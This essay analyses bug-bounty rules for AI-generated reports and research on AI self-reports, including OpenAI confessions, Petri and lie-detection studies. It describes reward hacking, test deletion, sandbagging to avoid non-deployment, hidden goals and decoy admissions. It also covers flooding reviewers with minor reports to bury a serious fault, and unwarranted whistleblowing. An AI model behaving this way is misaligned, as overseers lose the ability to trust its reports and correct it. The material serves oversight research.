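GitHub kept its bounties but tightened its rules in May 2026. Reports now need a working demonstration of what an attacker could do, according to GitHub's *Raising the bar*. GitHub closes reports of problems on its published list of ineligible findings as "not applicable", which can lower the reporter's Signal. For findings that lead to a fix but pose no significant risk, it gives company merchandise instead of money.

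When a company asks for a demonstration, the reporter does much of the checking. Suppose he takes as long as the engineer would, two hours to demonstrate a real flaw and half an hour to give up on a false one, and values his time at $100 an hour. With a $500 bounty, he gains $300 from a real finding and loses $50 on a false one. Checking is therefore worth his time only if the hit rate is above 14%, which is also the company's break-even rate. The two rates match because the bounty is half of what the flaw is worth. He sends only the findings he managed to demonstrate, so the company sees few false ones.

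GitHub still has to test the demonstration, since an AI can invent one. GitHub allows AI tools as long as a person has validated the result. This rule makes more sense than a ban, because a reviewer can test a demonstration but can't easily tell whether a person or an AI wrote the report.

### Apple's cap and Google's pause

Apple limits how many reports each researcher can have open at once and imposes temporary waiting periods. HotHardware, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Italian security company Bynario used AI to find more than 50 potential macOS vulnerabilities in three weeks. One could let an attacker take full control of a Mac and was worth an estimated $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. Apple's system rejected the report of this flaw because Bynario had reached its limit. Apple later contacted the company to review the flaw by hand.

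A cap on open reports applies no matter how serious the next finding is, and it gets tighter as reviewers fall behind. A researcher allowed five open reports can send five a week if each review takes a week, but only one every two weeks if each takes ten. Apple could reduce the risk of holding back a serious finding by letting researchers swap it for a weaker open report, or by exempting findings whose demonstration a computer can verify.

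Google went further and, on October 1, 2026, paused most new reports to the bounty programme for its own open-source software. It called the "vast majority" of automated submissions slop, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bounties for open source* (2026). Google still accepts reports of supply chain problems, which can spread to many other programs, and directs other researchers to its remaining bounty schemes and to a programme that pays for patches. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

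The pause spares reviewers the work of dismissing false reports, but it also blocks real ones. The exception for supply chain flaws makes sense because one real find can justify checking many false reports.

HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins says curl's experience looks different from many other programmes'. Most of HackerOne's customers pay for people and AI tools to filter reports first, while open-source projects have small teams and little protection. Google's pause suggests that a large company can also run short of reviewers, at least for programmes that cover a lot of public code.

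### Newcomers, new accounts and old scores

Stricter rules make it harder for a newcomer to build a record. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, received more than 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January and began requiring a Signal of 1.0. It initially made an exception for new researchers, but on February 19, 2026, it stopped accepting their reports through HackerOne, according to an update to *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). They now have to contact the security team on Slack, a messaging service. Newcomers can build a Signal on other programmes first, but they couldn't if every programme had the same rule.

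HackerOne's trial reports avoid that problem, but luck plays a large part when a newcomer has only three attempts. If 14% of a newcomer's findings are real, which is enough for the company to break even, there is a 64% chance that all three reports are false. The newcomer would then have to wait 90 days, while a luckier one with the same hit rate could keep submitting.

People with bad records can try to start again with a new account. HackerOne's points can't go below zero and a new account has 100, so anyone with fewer than 100 would gain points by doing so. A reputation penalty therefore can't be worse for someone than having to replace the account. Both platforms now require identity checks for bug bounties, and Bugcrowd forbids people to open a new account after a permanent ban. These measures make it harder to start again, but someone could still submit through a friend. Oyama and colleagues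 point out that identity checks also exclude some honest researchers. Deposits are hardest on people without ordinary bank accounts.

Scores can also be out of date, because they are based on past reports and a researcher may have changed tools since. Suppose a researcher has had 50 valid reports in the past year and no false ones, which gives her a Signal of 7. She then starts forwarding AI findings, of which 14% are real and the rest are closed by programmes as not applicable. She can send about 70 of them before her Signal falls below 1.0. About 60 of those would be false, and dismissing them would cost $3,000 in total.

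After someone replaces a poor tool with a good one, their old reports can still count against them for up to a year on HackerOne. Old reports stop counting sooner on Bugcrowd, which uses a 90-day window, but a shorter window contains fewer reports, so luck has more effect on the score. A platform could ask reporters which tool they used and keep a separate hit rate for each, but reporters with a bad tool would have a reason to lie.

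## AI reports of misbehaviour, its own and other models'

A bounty platform can pay people for accurate reports and penalise them for false ones. Similarly, AI developers have started rewarding models in training for accurately reporting their own misconduct. For example, a coding agent that can't fix a bug may delete the test that exposes it. If the agent reports the deletion, an engineer can check the report like any other finding.

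### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one such method. After answering a user, the model is instructed to write a confession, a separate report that lists everything the answer was meant to do, assesses whether it did each one and notes any uncertainties. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

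In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each one, but its confession reported that it had missed the word counts. When OpenAI trained a model on tasks like this with a judge that was bad at counting, the model learned to write answers that the judge wrongly accepted. Its confessions still became more accurate, and by the end of training they reported almost every failure.

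For the main tests, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking and gave it tasks unlike those in its training, designed to make it scheme, cheat, break instructions or invent facts. Averaged over these tests, the chance that it misbehaved and then didn't confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all runs, including those in which the model behaved well:

$$4.4\% = \text{chance of misbehaving} \times \text{chance of not confessing after misbehaving}$$

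The 4.4% is the share of all runs in which the model misbehaved and did not confess. If the model misbehaved in half of the runs, it failed to confess to 8.8% of its misbehaviour, for a recall of about 91%. If it misbehaved in only a tenth of them, it failed to confess to 44%. A model that misbehaved once in 1,000 runs in everyday use and never confessed would score 0.1% on this measure, which looks far better than 4.4%.

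OpenAI doesn't give an average rate of false confessions in its announcement, but attributes most errors to honest confusion. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, because the model usually denied the misbehaviour or didn't mention it even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed an objective as a result. The trained model may just list more faults, which would make it more likely to include the one the researchers were looking for.

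### When misbehaviour is rare

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) measured false admissions in a related experiment in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answers a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully reports whether the answer was right. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models much longer tasks with a secret second goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more, and told them to keep the goal hidden. When asked afterwards, the original model always denied having a secret goal, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. The fine-tuned model falsely claimed to have a secret goal in 0% to 1% of the runs without one.

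Half of the runs had a secret goal, so almost every admission was true. The table assumes a model that confesses to 91% of its misbehaviour and shows how the hit rate falls as misbehaviour becomes rarer.

| Runs with misbehaviour | Hit rate if 1% of good runs bring a false confession | Hit rate if 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 48% |
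| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Small tests can't show which column applies. Li and colleagues had 80 runs without a secret goal, 20 for each of four tasks. Even if none of the 80 had led to a false admission, the true rate could have been as high as 3.7%.

Suppose that the engineer's company gives a coding agent 10,000 tasks a month and it cheats on 10 of them. With a false confession rate of 1%, she receives about 9 true confessions and 100 false ones. If each confession takes as long to check as a bug report and uncovering each case of cheating is worth $1,000, she gains about $2,300 by checking them all. If the agent cheated on only one task a month, checking them all would lose her about $4,300.

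A true admission also doesn't always mean that anything bad happened. The model that Li and colleagues trained reported the secret goal in its instructions, whether or not it had achieved that goal. It succeeded in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the task, so someone who cares only about completed misconduct would count fewer of its admissions as real.

### Anthropic's honesty and lie-detection study

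Wang and colleagues tested ways of making models more honest in five settings. In two, an ordinary Claude model gives false answers under pressure, for instance when a question implies that the user wants to do harm. The other three use models trained to lie or conceal something. On average, the models were honest 27% of the time. Fine-tuning on honest replies to prompts that encourage deception raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that asks for complete honesty raised it to 65%. More complicated methods, such as altering the model's internal activity, did worse.

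The researchers also asked models to judge whether their own earlier replies contained lies. The average area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a lie is rated more suspicious than an honest reply, was 0.82. The best combination of fine-tuning and prompting raised it to 0.88. Assuming normal curves, these figures correspond to a d′ of about 1.3 and 1.7, compared with 2.5 for the engineer's bug-finder. If one reply in 100 were a lie and 5% of honest replies were flagged, the average detector would catch 36% of the lies with a hit rate of 7%, and the best would catch 51% with a hit rate of 9%.

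Most of the detectors flagged about 5% of Claude's replies to everyday requests, which would mean 5,000 flags in 100,000 replies. If 100 of the 100,000 replies contained serious lies and a detector caught 80, its hit rate would be 1.6%. But some of the flagged replies contained errors, and Wang and colleagues count a false statement as a lie whenever the model generally knows better, even if it was only confused at the time. They thought 5% might be close to the true rate under that broad definition. They concluded, with a good deal of uncertainty, that many of the detectors may be "borderline useful" for searching old transcripts.

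One of their settings shows that a model's admission of an error can be weak evidence that it made one. They trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve maths problems well if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a weaker model. Without the password, they had the model write the user's next message after each solution. The model admitted an error in 77% of these messages when the solution was wrong, but also claimed one in 40% when the solution was correct.

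The likelihood ratio of an admission is therefore 77/40, or 1.9. If 5% of solutions are wrong, an admission raises the chance of an error only to 9%:

$$\frac{5}{95} \times \frac{77}{40} \approx 0.10, \quad \text{which is a probability of about } 9\%$$

Someone who rechecked every solution with an admission would reread about 419 out of 1,000 and find 39 of the 50 wrong ones. About 2% of the solutions without an admission would still be wrong.

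The model did better when the researchers quoted a solution back to it and asked whether it contained anything false. The area under the curve was 0.87, compared with the roughly 0.76 implied by the 77% and 40%. So it is worth trying another way of asking before giving up on a model's admissions.

### Petri

Models can also look for misbehaviour in other models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduces a free tool for this. A researcher describes a scenario, such as an AI adviser that learns its owners will soon make it recommend riskier investments. An AI auditor then plays the user and simulates the files and software around the model being tested. A judge model scores the conversation on 36 scales, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Researchers then read the conversations that look most interesting.

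In the first trial, five auditor models each ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, which produced 7,770 conversations. At half an hour each, reading them all would take almost 3,900 hours, while reading the highest-scoring 2% would take about 78.

Anthropic doesn't report what share of high-scoring conversations contained real misbehaviour. It warns that the judge sometimes flags harmless behaviour and misses subtle misconduct, and it advises researchers to read a representative sample. When the same judge scored the same conversations twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically between 0.75 and 0.85, so a conversation near the cut-off could score above it one time and below it the next. GPT-5 gave several OpenAI models, including itself, lower scores for misbehaviour than other judges did. Using judges from more than one developer makes such bias easier to spot.

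The auditor can also cause false findings. Early versions pressured models into behaviour that was of interest only if it arose on its own. The behaviour did occur in those conversations, but they are poor evidence of what the model would do in normal use.

Some of the models under test were themselves unreliable reporters. Given access to a fictional company's files and the freedom to act alone, they sometimes tried to report the company to outsiders. A few did this even when the files made clear that the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. Models that expected to report back to a user usually told the user instead. This is much safer, because a user can dismiss a mistaken report in a few minutes. A mistaken report to a regulator may do damage before anyone has checked it, so F in the break-even formula is much larger for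 those reports.

Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with the same instructions and surrounding software as in real use. Models can often detect when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only in tests would give the judge nothing to flag.

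### Is an admission easier to check than an answer?

Barak and colleagues argue that checking one thing a model reports having done wrong takes less work than finding everything wrong with its answer. Suppose an agent changes 40 files and reports that it deleted a test. An engineer can look for the test in five minutes, while reviewing the whole change might take her four hours.

This makes confessions worth checking at much lower hit rates. If she needs half an hour to confirm a true confession and five minutes to dismiss a false one, her break-even rate falls from 5.9% to 0.9%. Even if the agent cheated on only one task in 10,000 and falsely confessed on 1% of the others, checking its confessions would just about be worth her time.

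A model's confessions can be worth checking even if it hides most of its cheating. Suppose the agent cheats on 10 tasks out of 10,000, admits to only three of them, and falsely confesses to cheating on 10 others. The hit rate is 23%, and even at her original costs the engineer gains about $1,900 by checking all 13 confessions, although the agent has concealed 70% of its cheating.

Asking a model several times can also help. One of the models that Wang and colleagues studied had a hidden goal of pleasing the system that scores its replies, which led it to put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. It was honest about this goal 10% of the time with an honesty prompt alone and 36% of the time after fine-tuning. If each reply has an independent 10% chance of being honest, there is a 34% chance that at least one of four is. In the researchers' tests, four replies to their best honesty prompt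 helped an auditor about as much as one reply from the fine-tuned model. Repetition also produces more false confessions, so it is useful only if the auditor can test what the model admits. In this case, the auditor can ask for a few dozen recipes and count how many contain chocolate.

These arguments apply only to what the model admits. In the example with three true confessions, 7 of the other 9,987 tasks also involve cheating. The chance that any one of them does has fallen only from 0.1% to 0.07%, and the engineer can't find those seven without reviewing the work itself. Similarly, if the agent admits only something trivial, such as untidy comments, she can confirm it in seconds but learns nothing about whether it cheated.

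Training may even encourage trivial admissions. Barak and colleagues give an example in which a model has a 50% chance of fooling the judge if it hides its cheating. Honesty then earns more on average as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half of the time. In general, if d is the chance that the judge notices hidden cheating and a is the chance that it accepts a true admission, honesty pays when

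$$a > 1 - d$$

This condition is easy to meet if the cheating is obvious. If the cheating is so subtle that the judge would notice it only 1% of the time, the judge has to accept a true admission more than 99% of the time. A complicated explanation of a subtle trick could easily fail that test. The model would then earn more by listing a few harmless faults and leaving out the trick.

Doubling the reward for admitting serious misbehaviour would bring the required acceptance rate below 50%. But a model that had done nothing wrong would then gain by inventing a serious fault whenever it had a better than even chance of convincing the judge. The same incentive fills bug bounty queues with false reports.

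Motives are harder to check than actions. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. This was the only test in which Barak and colleagues saw confessions apparently get worse after training. In most of the cases the judge counted as failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not to doing so to stay below the limit. The researchers regard these cases as borderline. An engineer can confirm that the answers are wrong by marking them. To learn why the model gave them, she would have to run the same questions many times with and without the warning and compare the scores.

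Some claims about goals may have no such test. Wang and colleagues were unsure how well the model with the chocolate habit understood its own goal, and so how honest it could have been about it. An auditor could still check its claim to add chocolate to recipes by counting how often it did so. But even a thousand replies would do little to test a claim to value human welfare above all else, because a model that only wanted to appear that way would write much the same ones.

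Confessions also cover only what someone thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that reading a model's written reasoning is more likely to turn up problems nobody anticipated. In many of their tests, a monitor that read confessions did worse than one that read the reasoning. Some of those tests were a poor match for confessions, because they measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done anything wrong.

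Written reasoning may be getting less useful for detecting misbehaviour. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges that its newest model's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. Confessions could partly make up for this, since they still worked for GPT-5 Thinking when it produced no written reasoning. But all the published confession results are for that older model, and a more capable model may be better at judging what it can leave out of a confession.

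### When the source chooses what to report

So far, we have used hit rates on the assumption that the AI's mistakes are honest. If 14% of a bug-finder's last 500 findings were correct, about 14% of its next 500 on similar code will probably be correct too. But a source that chooses its reports for their effect on the reader can set its hit rate at any level, and can change it when something important is at stake.

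Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her agent hides serious misconduct. Over a year it reports 50 small faults of its own, and she confirms every one. Her estimate should still be 10%, because an agent that hides serious misconduct would report small faults just as readily as an honest one, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

She could learn more by setting up tasks in which she knows serious cheating has occurred and seeing whether the agent admits it. Suppose an honest agent always admits it, and a strategic one does so only when it recognises the test, which happens 80% of the time. After ten admissions in ten tests, the chance that the agent is strategic falls from 10% to 1.2%. If a strategic agent recognised 99% of the tests, the chance would fall only to 9.1%. If recognition depended entirely on a feature that all ten tests shared, the last nine admissions would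 add no evidence to the first.

A source can also submit more reports than its reviewers can check. If the engineer can check 40 reports a week, an agent that would lose reward for omitting a serious fault can hide it among 400 plausible minor ones. If she checks them in random order, she has a 10% chance of reaching it in the first week. Sorting the reports by severity won't help if the agent supplies the ratings. She could instead require the agent to list its worst fault first and penalise it heavily if she finds a worse one further down, which works as long as she sometimes checks the later reports.

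The published tests show little sign of such behaviour. When OpenAI's model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or it hadn't noticed its mistake. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to lie could often identify their own lies when asked in a separate conversation. They take this as some evidence that consistent deception doesn't easily arise by default, but they made little effort to build a model that would keep up its lies.

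Li and colleagues ran the closest experiment to a strategic admission. They gave their fine-tuned model an innocent decoy goal that it could mention if it revealed that it had a second objective. The model mentioned the decoy in 10% to 32% of interrogations, depending on the task. It revealed as much about its real goal as it had without the decoy in three of the four tasks, but less in the fourth. A reviewer who stopped at the first plausible admission would sometimes have recorded the decoy instead of the real goal. The model was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model would come up with this tactic on its own.

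The engineer can still use a report without trusting its source if she can fully check it. If the agent says it deleted a test, she can confirm that the test is missing, whatever the agent's reason for mentioning it. To find out what the agent leaves out, she has to review a random sample of the tasks on which it reported no misbehaviour. If it hides serious cheating on one in 1,000 of those tasks, she would have to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a case.
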